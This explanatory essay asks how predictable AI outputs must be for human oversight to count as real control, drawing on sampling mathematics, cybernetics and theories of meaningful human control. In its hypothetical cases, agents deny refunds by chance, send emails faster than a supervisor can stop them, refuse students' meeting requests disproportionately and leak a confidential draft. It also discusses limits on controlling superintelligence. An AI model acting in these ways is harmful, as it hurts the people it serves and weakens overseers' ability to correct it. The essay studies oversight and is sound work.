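# How predictable must an AI system's outputs be for human oversight to count as real control?

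## What the question asks and how a model produces an output

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement in which a person instructs, watches, reviews, corrects or stops an AI system. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers often ask for something stronger called meaningful human control, which means enough control that it is fair to attribute the outcome to a person. Much of their disagreement about what this requires concerns foresight, because people who use AI systems often cannot predict what a system will produce.

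An artist who types a description into an image generator can expect the image to include most of what the description names, but can predict little else about it. The US Copyright Office tried this with a prompt for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system produced the cat, filled in the breed, colouring, size, pose and expression that the prompt had left open, and added clothes under the robe and an incongruous human hand, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. Artists deal with such surprises by trying again. Jason Allen, an American artist, said he entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times for one image, according to IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025).

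An officer who activates a weapon that selects its own targets knows what kind of object it will search for, such as an air-defence radar, and has set the area and hours of the search. But the officer does not know which radar the weapon will strike, exactly when, or who will be standing beside it, and cannot undo a mistaken strike by trying again.

A loan officer who confirms a model's credit score sees the score before making a decision. The same application would get the same score tomorrow, and the officer may know that missed payments lower it. But the officer may still be unable to predict the next applicant's score or say how the model weighed this applicant's history. The officer also doesn't know whether this applicant would repay, which the score only estimates.

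People describe all three as being in control, but copyright law, the law on autonomous weapons and data protection law each test that description differently. Governments have started to demand control in general terms. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must "always retain control over AI systems", a principle the UK Prime Minister's Office published the same day in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want, "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The other three concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. None specifies how far ahead, or in how much detail, anyone has to be able to tell that AI is going wrong. This gap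 matters more because the technical safeguards are weak. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### From a prompt to an output

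A generative model produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt, which is the instruction and other material a user gives it. A language model produces its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text so far, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again with the new token as part of its input.

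Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through one such step with invented numbers. The system is a customer-support agent, a program that can act on orders as well as reply, and the text so far is "refund order please". To keep the arithmetic small they allow only four next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The model's scores for these are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A formula called the softmax turns scores into probabilities:

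pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, K is the size of the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. They add up to 19.125, so looking up the order has a probability of 12.182 / 19.125, or 63.7 percent.

The decoder could take the most likely token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, but the text can become repetitive. Decoders usually sample instead, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The four probabilities divide a line from 0 to 1 into four stretches, each as long as its token's probability. The program generates a number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose stretch contains it. If the number is 0.41, the agent looks up the order; if it is 0.70, the agent escalates the case; and if it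 is above about 0.981, the agent sends the customer a refusal.

Temperature changes the lengths of the stretches while leaving the scores alone:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A low temperature makes the refusal rare, but no temperature above zero makes it impossible. Top-k sampling can rule it out by keeping only the k most likely tokens, and so can top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.8 in this example, only the first two options remain, with probabilities of about 76 and 24 percent, so the agent cannot deny the request at this step. People more often adjust sampling to improve the quality of the text, since purely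 random sampling produces poor text, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers.

Users are losing these settings on some of the leading models, which leaves the provider to decide how much the answers vary. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list a new version, dated 21 October 2026, of the programming interface that other firms' software uses to call its Claude models. That version runs at a temperature of 1.0 and rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic API Version Rejects Requests With Three Sampling Fields*. Developers can keep using the older version, but Claude models from 4.7 onward run only on the default settings anyway. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the three settings as removed for Claude Opus 4.7. At least one OpenAI model allows only the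 default temperature of 1, according to an error message that a developer posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's forum.

The random numbers come from an algorithm, and a seed is the number that starts it. With the same seed, model and input, the draws repeat. Image generators such as Midjourney also use seeds. Midjourney starts from a field of visual noise, like television static, which the seed determines, and a user who repeats both prompt and seed gets a nearly identical picture, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). A fixed seed does not guarantee an exact repeat on a hosted service, where small differences in the arithmetic can change the result when the choice between options is close. Repeating a seed is useful for testing, but it is little help to a person deciding whether to generate a picture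 in the first place, because nobody can tell from the seed what that picture will look like.

Since each token depends on the ones before it, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

In the formal version given in *Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt stays fixed and everything after it is drawn from the resulting conditional distribution. One prompt therefore defines a distribution of outputs, of which the user normally sees only one. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token continuations for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Most are gibberish with negligible probability, but outputs vary even when one token is strongly favored at each step. If the most likely token has a probability of 90 percent at every step, the most likely 20-token answer comes up about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰),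 and the most likely 200-token answer less than once in a billion runs. It is therefore practically impossible to predict the exact wording of a sampled text unless it is very short. Its meaning may be quite easy to predict, because many of the possible wordings give the same reply.

The user also does not know the distribution from which the output is drawn, and nobody can work it out from the words of the prompt. The Copyright Office suggests that uncertainty about how a prompt will influence the output may be inherent in models with billions of parameters, the numerical values that determine a model's behaviour. It adds that even expert researchers have limited ability to predict what a specific model will do. Users often do not see the full input either. ChatGPT, for instance, expands a user's request into a longer prompt before passing it to the image model DALL·E 3, and an agent's input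 may include hidden instructions, stored memories and retrieved documents. Greedy decoding would remove the randomness of the draw, but the user would still not know the distribution or see the full input.

### Models that return a single number

A simple credit-scoring model multiplies each detail of an application by a fixed weight, adds up the results and outputs the total, perhaps after converting it into a probability of default. It has no decoder, and the same input always produces the same output.

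A language model contains something quite similar. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the token scores are calculated deterministically under controlled conditions, so the same input gives the same scores. The variation they trace to sampling enters when the decoder then draws a token, and it grows because each draw feeds into the next calculation. The generative model is therefore roughly a scoring model followed by a random draw, with the two steps repeated several hundred times.

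The artist learns something by running the same prompt again and may get a better picture, but the loan officer who resubmits the same application gets the same score and learns nothing. Most of the remaining uncertainty in lending comes from outside the model. If a score corresponds to a 5 percent risk of default, about one in twenty borrowers with that score will fail to repay, and rerunning the model won't show which ones.

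### Before, during and after the run

A person can control an AI system by instructing it beforehand, by intervening while it runs, or by accepting or rejecting its outputs. These methods require different kinds of foresight, and some people can use only one of them.

Someone who can only instruct a system must rely on foresight. That person needs a fair idea of the distribution of outputs, including the unlikely ones, but does not have to predict the particular output. In the support example, a refusal has a probability of 1.9 percent at a temperature of 1. If 100 customers send messages that produce the same scores, the chance that at least one gets a refusal is about 86 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, that chance is below 10 percent. A manager who releases the agent without knowing this has still caused the refusal, but can hardly claim to have decided on it. If nobody can recall the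 weapon after launch, the officer is in the same position as the manager, with far more at stake.

To intervene during a run, a supervisor needs to predict only a short way ahead, but must do so repeatedly. An agent works in rounds. The model generates text, the surrounding software turns the text into an action, and the result of the action goes into the next round's input. Small differences can grow quickly in this loop. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another, a change of a few tokens that returns a different set of people. Predicting the twentieth action before the first is therefore much harder than predicting what the next action will do once the software has proposed it. Hydari and Iqbal recommend checking actions and their details before execution, especially when customers,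 records, money or security are at stake. A supervisor with such a checkpoint does not need to predict the whole run, provided there is time to look and the system actually waits. Burnham's first guardrail applies mainly at this point. The supervisor still has to recognise that a run is going wrong before the harm is complete, which requires prediction, even if only a few seconds ahead.

Once an output exists, nobody needs to predict it, so selection can replace much of the foresight otherwise needed. Suppose that only one picture in a hundred would satisfy an artist, who cannot tell in advance which one. In 624 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.8 percent. (Allen revised the prompts along the way, so the real odds were presumably better.) The arithmetic is the same as for the refusals, but repetition helps the artist, who can throw away the failures, and hurts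 the manager, whose customers receive them.

The loan officer also acts afterwards, but has only one score to follow or reject. Confirming it adds something only if the officer can predict the consequences of approving or refusing the loan and has independent grounds for suspecting that a score is wrong, such as a document the model never received. A reviewer of an agent's work has a related problem, because a tidy final answer can hide a bad intermediate step. Hydari and Iqbal therefore advise keeping a record of the whole run, including the inputs, actions and results of each round.

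A person must also be able to reject an output before it takes effect. An artist can consider a picture for as long as they like before using it, and a bank can hold a refusal letter while someone checks the file. But once an agent has paid a refund, its supervisor can only try to recover the money, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

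## Predictable, deterministic and controllable: three different properties

Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what a system will do. It depends on who is forecasting, what information they have and how detailed the forecast must be. A bank's engineer who can run the credit model beforehand knows an applicant's exact score, while the loan officer knows only that missed payments will lower it. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech cannot predict the wording, and may want it to be surprising, but can still expect a speech that follows the outline and contains no insults.

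*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which uses the speech as an example, gives a formal definition with the forecaster built in. Take a set of forecasters, F_b, who share a budget b of data, time or computing power. At a given moment, each uses the record so far to put a probability on a later outcome v, and a scoring rule S penalises forecasts that turn out far from the mark. Unpredictability is the average penalty of the best forecaster in the set:

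Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], taken over all forecasts p̂ in F_b

The Brier score penalizes a forecast by the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If a bent coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the best forecast is always 0.7, and the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A bigger budget cannot lower that average, because the uncertainty lies in the coin. Other outcomes look random until someone works harder and finds the pattern, so for them Q falls as the budget grows.

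A system is deterministic if it gives the same output every time the input and all settings are the same. This depends only on the system, not on anyone's ability to predict its output. People have often confused determinism with predictability, partly because the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explained determinism by imagining an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future. Real forecasters are finite, and for them the two properties are "simply not logically connected at all", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*.

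### Where the properties come apart

An image generator running on a fixed seed is nearly deterministic, yet nobody knows in advance what picture a new prompt will produce. After one run, people can predict the picture that the same prompt and seed will produce, although the generator has not changed. Someone with unlimited computing power could have predicted the first picture too, but perhaps only by doing the same computation as the generator.

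A pinball's path quickly becomes hard to predict, even though physical laws determine every movement. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk. After twelve bounces, it has grown by a factor of about 244 million, enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of the disk. Yet any player can predict that the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom.

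A fair die is random, but its odds are known exactly. Nobody can guess the next roll with better than a one in six chance of being right. But over 600 rolls, the number of sixes will fall between 82 and 118 about 95 percent of the time, so a casino can plan its year around dice games without being able to predict the rolls on any given evening.

Astronomers can predict an eclipse decades ahead, to the minute, and can do nothing to delay it.

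A thermostat is the opposite case. In a comment on *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, a reader pointed out that someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat doesn't need to forecast the weather, because it measures the room's temperature and switches the heating on when it drops. In a well-controlled system, disturbances leave no trace in what is being controlled. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby illustrates this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a buyer choosing between two water baths, who should choose the one whose temperature record gives no clue to the heat and cold that reached it during the test.

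### A chess engine stronger than its owner

The owner of a very strong chess engine can predict that it will beat them, but not which moves it will play. Yudkowsky describes the same situation with the world champion Garry Kasparov, and then with a friend who drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn and may not even know where in the city they start, but he still trusts that they will arrive and gets into the car. For that, he only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well and knows the city.

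This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to predict its exact moves when they made it better at chess than themselves, but they still knew that it would steer towards winning positions.

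The article distinguishes this from ordinary randomness with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. At each turn, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecasts of the next move are the same for both players, but your forecasts of the game are very different. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered. Well-calibrated probabilities for every step can therefore omit the most important information about the result.

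Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the chess point into a proof that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any human. A person who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. Yampolskiy repeated the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), as part of a larger argument about whether people can control such systems.

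The proof covers only exact and consistent prediction of specific actions, and Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can still do better than chance. It also assumes that the person predicts by thinking. An owner who runs a second copy of a deterministic chess engine on the same settings can learn its reply to any position before the first copy plays it, without getting any better at chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* accordingly says only that the designer loses the ability to predict exact moves "without machine aid". In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, the designer keeps even that ability, since people already know the best play.

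Yampolskiy also reports several replies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence's values would largely determine what the world became, so a forecaster should ask whose values it will have. Michael Nielsen argued that we can at least exclude some futures, such as those that break the laws of physics. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that we can predict some processes in outline even when we have no shortcut for calculating their details. These forecasts are all less detailed than the ones Yampolskiy rules out, so he and his critics can both be right.

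A coarse forecast is enough for the chess player, who cares about the result and whose engine can't affect anything beyond the board. It may not be enough for the passenger, because the friend driving may run red lights to reach the airport on time. Yampolskiy points out that countless paths lead to any desirable state of the world, most of them with unwanted side effects. An owner who wants to win without losing the queen has to change the engine's objective or check its moves, because a strong engine may still sacrifice the queen to win.

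### Does control need predictability?

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists control among the things that depend on predictability, and illustrates the value of predictability with six self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5 percent. One does well or badly depending on how winding the road is, so a passenger who knows this can decide when to use it. Another fails in no pattern that a simple model can find, so its passenger can't predict when it will fail.

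The philosophical argument for the dependence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To control an outcome is to bring it about as one intends.
2. One can intend only what one can foresee.
3. So control reaches no further than foresight.

The first premise explains why people can predict an eclipse but can't control it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. Reliability matters because people can get what they intend by luck. *The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013) describes Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings and hits the home run he intended. Frankie had no control over it, because he would have missed if the ball had come in slightly faster or an inch higher.

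Shepherd therefore measures control by the rate of success across many varied circumstances. In his example, Bill aims at the bullseye 100 times. He hits it 11 times, lands within one inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is thus 11, 46 or 82 percent, depending on how exact the result must be. Predictability also depends on how precisely the outcome is described.

The premise leaves out effects that a person foresees but doesn't intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He doesn't intend to poison anyone, but he knows what will happen and could stop. It would be odd to say that the poisoning was outside his control. However, this exception doesn't extend control beyond foresight, because he foresees the harm.

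The second premise is harder to defend. It has some support in ordinary speech. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that it sounds peculiar to say "I intend to do it, but I might not do it". According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, few philosophers would say that people who put their chance of winning the lottery at one in a million intend to win. But Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may be making all ten intentionally without knowing whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet.

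Defenders of the premise can answer that belief comes in degrees, and that intending something requires more confidence than one would otherwise have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers this answer. It is better than replying that the man intends only to try, because he would hardly say he had done what he intended if the tenth sheet came out blank. But it weakens the premise considerably. The man needs some grounds for expecting ten copies, though nobody has said how strong they must be. He doesn't need to predict how dark each copy will be, unless that is part of what he intends.

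### Feedback, veto and time

Even in its weaker form, the premise limits control to what people foresee at the start only if they must form their intentions then and cannot act again. Ashby gives the example of a driver on a winding lane. The driver could not have listed the steering wheel's constant movements before setting out, but keeps the car almost the same distance from the verge by continually seeing where it is and correcting it. The driver needs to foresee only what turning the wheel will do over the next second or so.

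A veto lets a person see an output before deciding whether to release it. An artist who decides to publish a finished picture forms that intention after seeing it, so the artist only has to foresee the effects of publication. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes forecasts made before a system runs from "reactive" forecasts, such as those of a content filter, which use the output but are made before its release. Reactive forecasts are easier, especially for safety.

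So control does not always require predicting a system's outputs before it runs. Someone who thinks that control needs predictability can reply that feedback helps only if a person or device can see errors and undo them in time, and Ashby accepts this. For example, a mouse that reacts to the sight of a cat can reach its hole before the claws strike. A regulator that cannot finish its response before the outcome begins to take shape can at best limit the damage. Speeding up the signal sometimes solves the problem. When it doesn't, a better decision rule or a stronger response won't help either, because the channel that carries the corrections is the bottleneck, as *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) emphasises.

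A thermostat can correct errors after they occur because rooms cool slowly and a degree of cold does no harm. But if an AI agent sends one email a second and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, about 30 emails will already have gone out, and stopping the agent won't bring them back. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail with agents for reasons like these, especially when actions are irreversible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for a checkpoint before high-impact actions, an undo function where feasible, and software that can hold a risky action for approval while it continues with others that don't depend on it. Holding an action gives the supervisor time to review it, but only if somebody classified it as risky in advance.

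### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Time is not the only limit on feedback. Imagine a heater with three settings, which keep a room 5, 15 or 25 degrees warmer than the air outside. The room then reaches these temperatures:

| Outside | Low (+5) | Medium (+15) | High (+25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15°C | 20°C | 30°C | 40°C |
| 5°C | 10°C | 20°C | 30°C |
| −5°C | 0°C | 10°C | 20°C |

Three settings are enough to hold the room at 20°C in all three kinds of weather. If the high setting breaks, the remaining two cannot compensate for all three. When it is −5°C outside, the room can then reach only 10°C, no matter how good the thermometer is or how clever the person at the dial is.

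Ashby proved the general rule, which he called the law of requisite variety. It assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, as they do in each column of the table. With r disturbances and c responses, the number of different outcomes then cannot be smaller than r/c. To hold the outcome constant, a controller therefore needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to cancel. Nine kinds of weather and three settings leave at least three room temperatures. In logarithms to base 2 the division becomes a subtraction, with V_D, V_R and V_O standing for the variety of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes:

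V_O ≥ V_D − V_R = log₂ 9 − log₂ 3 = 3.17 − 1.58 ≈ 1.58 bits

The law is a mathematical fact about tables, not an experimental finding, so no invention can get around it. It sets only a minimum, and meeting that minimum doesn't guarantee control. A heater with nine useless settings would meet it.

A controller must also be able to tell disturbances apart so that it can match its responses to them. A supervisor with nine corrections who can distinguish only three kinds of fault is no better off than one with three corrections. An audit has a similar weakness when it is the only form of oversight, because it happens once while an agent keeps producing new behaviour. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes this point as an application of Ashby's idea, not as a mathematical proof.

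A controller can manage with fewer responses if some disturbances make no difference. Good insulation might make nine kinds of weather feel like three inside the room, so three settings could be enough. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet still finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. A controller can also manage with fewer responses if the target is wide. Someone who is comfortable anywhere between 10°C and 20°C would never notice that the high setting had broken.

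A stop button is the extreme case. If stopping an agent leads to the same harmless result whatever has gone wrong, the assumption behind the law fails, and a single response can deal with any number of faults. This makes a veto an efficient way to prevent harm but a poor way to get a particular piece of work done, because it can guarantee only that nothing happens. Stopping isn't always harmless either, since an agent halted halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

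Ashby separates the controller, who chooses the target, from the regulator, which cancels the disturbances, and shows that a perfect regulator gives the controller complete control. The person in charge therefore does not have to supply all the variety of responses. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C, for example, doesn't need to know how to heat a room. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a dictator acting alone can regulate a country only to the extent that one person can, and a supervisor with a hundred agents is in much the same position unless automatic checks do most of the regulating.

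### The narrower claim

The original argument fails because people often control outcomes without being able to forecast the disturbances, the path or the exact output. But if control means reliable success in Shepherd's sense, it still implies that a well-informed observer can predict the outcome. Anyone who knows what a person intends, and how often the person succeeds, can forecast the outcome as specifically as the intention describes it. If the man with the carbon paper gets ten legible copies nine times out of ten, an observer who knows this can predict them with 90 percent confidence, even if the man himself has no idea whether he will succeed.

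The person in control doesn't have to be that forecaster. But someone who knowingly relies on an arrangement, as a supervisor of AI should, has to foresee the range of disturbances it will meet, what the available responses will do, and how long an error will stay correctable. The buyer of the heater, for example, has to know whether the temperature ever falls to −5°C, but doesn't have to forecast next Tuesday's weather. Theories of meaningful human control add their own demands on what the person must understand.

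If nobody can intervene after the system starts, as with a weapon that nobody can recall, people need all of this foresight before it starts, and the original conclusion is nearly true.

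## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Shepherd's percentages measure how often people achieve what they intend, but not whether a particular outcome can fairly be attributed to a person. Campaigners and diplomats were concerned with fair attribution when they began to demand meaningful human control of autonomous weapons. The phrase won wide support before anyone had worked out what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to develop a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

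They start by observing that a person can take part in a process, and even cause its result, without controlling it in the relevant sense. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on has no information on which to base a decision. An operator with better controls may still overestimate what the machine can do, or be in no state to react.

### Guidance control

The theory adapts "guidance control", an account of responsibility for everyday actions that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On their view, people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes fully explain it. They hold that responsibility depends on the kind of process that led to the action, which must meet two requirements.

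On this account, control requires an agent that would, in a broad enough range of circumstances, recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, divides this requirement into two capacities, receptivity (recognising reasons) and reactivity (acting on them). A person with agoraphobia lacks reactivity if they see someone in the street who needs help and accept that they ought to go out, but cannot leave the house.

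The decision process must also be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing and subliminal persuasion. People own a decision process when they understand that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person can't predict how the coin will land, but knows the method is random and so can't blame the coin for the result. Ownership therefore depends on knowing what kind of method one is using, even if one can't predict its result.

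### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count an AI system as part of the process through which people act, so they apply Fischer and Ravizza's requirements to the people and the system together. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires the combined system to respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances.

They define tracking with the help of the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose theory of knowledge excludes beliefs that are true by luck. A television viewer sees Roger Federer serving for the Wimbledon title against Rafael Nadal, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed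 the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick holds that someone who knows a fact would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

A weapon's sensors track the presence of children at a target if they would report children when children were there and not otherwise. The weapon must also track its commander's reasons. If the presence of children is a reason for the commander to call off the attack, their presence must lead the weapon to do so.

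A system can give good results and still fail this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to tell pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies without error. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the program had learned to look for snow and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracking and predictability can therefore each occur without the other. Anyone who knows about the snow can predict the program's answers, including its mistakes, but the program doesn't track the difference between the animals. An example from *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the opposite case. The head of a research group puts an AI agent in charge of her correspondence. It handles dozens of messages an hour, and she can hardly predict which ones it will answer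 this afternoon or in what words. It can still track her reasons, provided its behaviour would change if they did.

The word "demonstrably" reintroduces a need for foresight. A claim about how a system would respond is a conditional forecast, such as that a car would brake if a pedestrian stepped out. Someone needs grounds for a great many such forecasts, including some about situations that have never occurred, but nobody has to predict which of those situations will arise.

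The relevant reasons may also extend well beyond the next action. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in later work that Veluwenkamp (2022) quotes, note that a car steering right may serve its driver's intention to leave the motorway, her plan to go home, or her goal of doing well at work after a good night's sleep. They call the more immediate reasons proximal and the more remote ones distal. A system can respond well to proximal reasons while failing to respond to distal ones. In Baum and colleagues' example, the agent declines meetings all week, each time for a good reason, such as a slot already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so they are refused disproportionately often. The head of the group takes supervision seriously and would object if she saw this pattern, which no single refusal reveals.

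Baum and colleagues want her to write down her distal reasons before the agent starts, along with limits on what it may do and conditions under which it must hand a decision back. She then reads the record of its work and revises what she wrote. They don't expect her to foresee every case, since she will notice some of her own commitments only when the agent has gone against them.

### Tracing

Ownership becomes the tracing condition. Philosophers already used "tracing" for cases where responsibility goes back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink while knowing that they would drive. With an AI system, responsibility can also go back to other people, such as its designers. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities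 and the possible effects of its use. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

This condition explicitly requires someone to foresee the system's possible effects, though not its particular output. The same person must also have a sense of responsibility for its use. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will take responsibility for using it, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control, because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

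This kind of control demands a lot of commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether civilians may be nearby, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off immediately. They doubt that official procedures alone will enable commanders to assess all this, and call for training. They also suggest simplifying the environment in which a system operates. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control in a lane closed to cyclists, because nobody there needs to foresee how it would treat them.

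It is less clear how deep the understanding must go. Kozlovski asks whether the person needs expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only needs to know how it typically behaves. He notes that the theory is deliberately vague here so that designers can adapt it to different uses.

Baum and colleagues argue that a person may have to answer even for a harm that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the agent exposes a confidential draft through a kind of exchange that had never come up before. They think the head of the group must still answer for it, which means explaining and justifying how she set the agent up. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are not answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against leaks in general, and that she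 needed to foresee only the type of harm, not this instance of it.

Being answerable for the leak doesn't mean that she is to blame, since she may have a good excuse, or that she controlled it. Baum and colleagues accept that anyone who delegates to such an agent gives up control over particular messages, so their argument is stronger on who owes an explanation than on who was in control.

### What an individual overseer needs

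Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a single overseer needs in order to reduce risks, and set four conditions:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | The stop button doesn't work |
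| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | A warning leaves only seconds to react |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The job is so dull that attention drifts |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | A racist overseer marks down applicants of colour |

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so they summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They take their notion of self-control from Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, so the two theories share a source. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the four conditions and adds advice from the psychology of work. For example, a satisfying job may encourage good intentions, though designers can't prevent bad ones.

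Foresight is part of epistemic access. The overseer must know which interventions are possible and what each would lead to, but can be ignorant of much else. Sometimes an instant of foresight is enough. Sterz and colleagues accept that oversight can be effective when someone realises that a factory robot is milliseconds away from injuring a worker and hits the stop button by reflex.

The theories differ on overseers with bad intentions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and gains the advantage she wanted. They consider the attack to be under meaningful human control and the commander clearly culpable. She would be an ineffective overseer by Sterz and colleagues' definition, because she had no wish to reduce the risk. A law that requires only meaningful human control therefore doesn't require anyone to use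 that control well.

In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) distinguishes causal from normative control, crediting the distinction to Nguyen and colleagues' survey *On controllability in agentic AI* (2026). Causal control is the technical ability to intervene in a system. Normative control also requires that the intervention be informed, justified and made by a competent authority. Foresight matters only to normative control, since anyone can press a button without knowing what it does. Cao applies the distinction to artists who repeatedly click "regenerate". They leave plenty of causal traces but may gradually lose track of why they reject one picture and keep another. A large number of attempts, such as Allen's 624, is therefore weak evidence of normative control.

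### Reasons that form during the work

The tracking condition is easiest to apply when people have their reasons before the system responds to them, as a commander usually does. Cao argues that artists often don't have theirs in advance. They may discover a direction through an unexpected picture, or drop their original goal after comparing and rejecting several versions.

In Cao's example, a user asks for a cat in boots and gets a picture of one. Cao calls this an extremely impoverished form of tracking, even though the system seems to have tracked the request perfectly. If the user then changes settings and chooses among many candidates, they may still be choosing only from what the model, its default style and its interface make easy.

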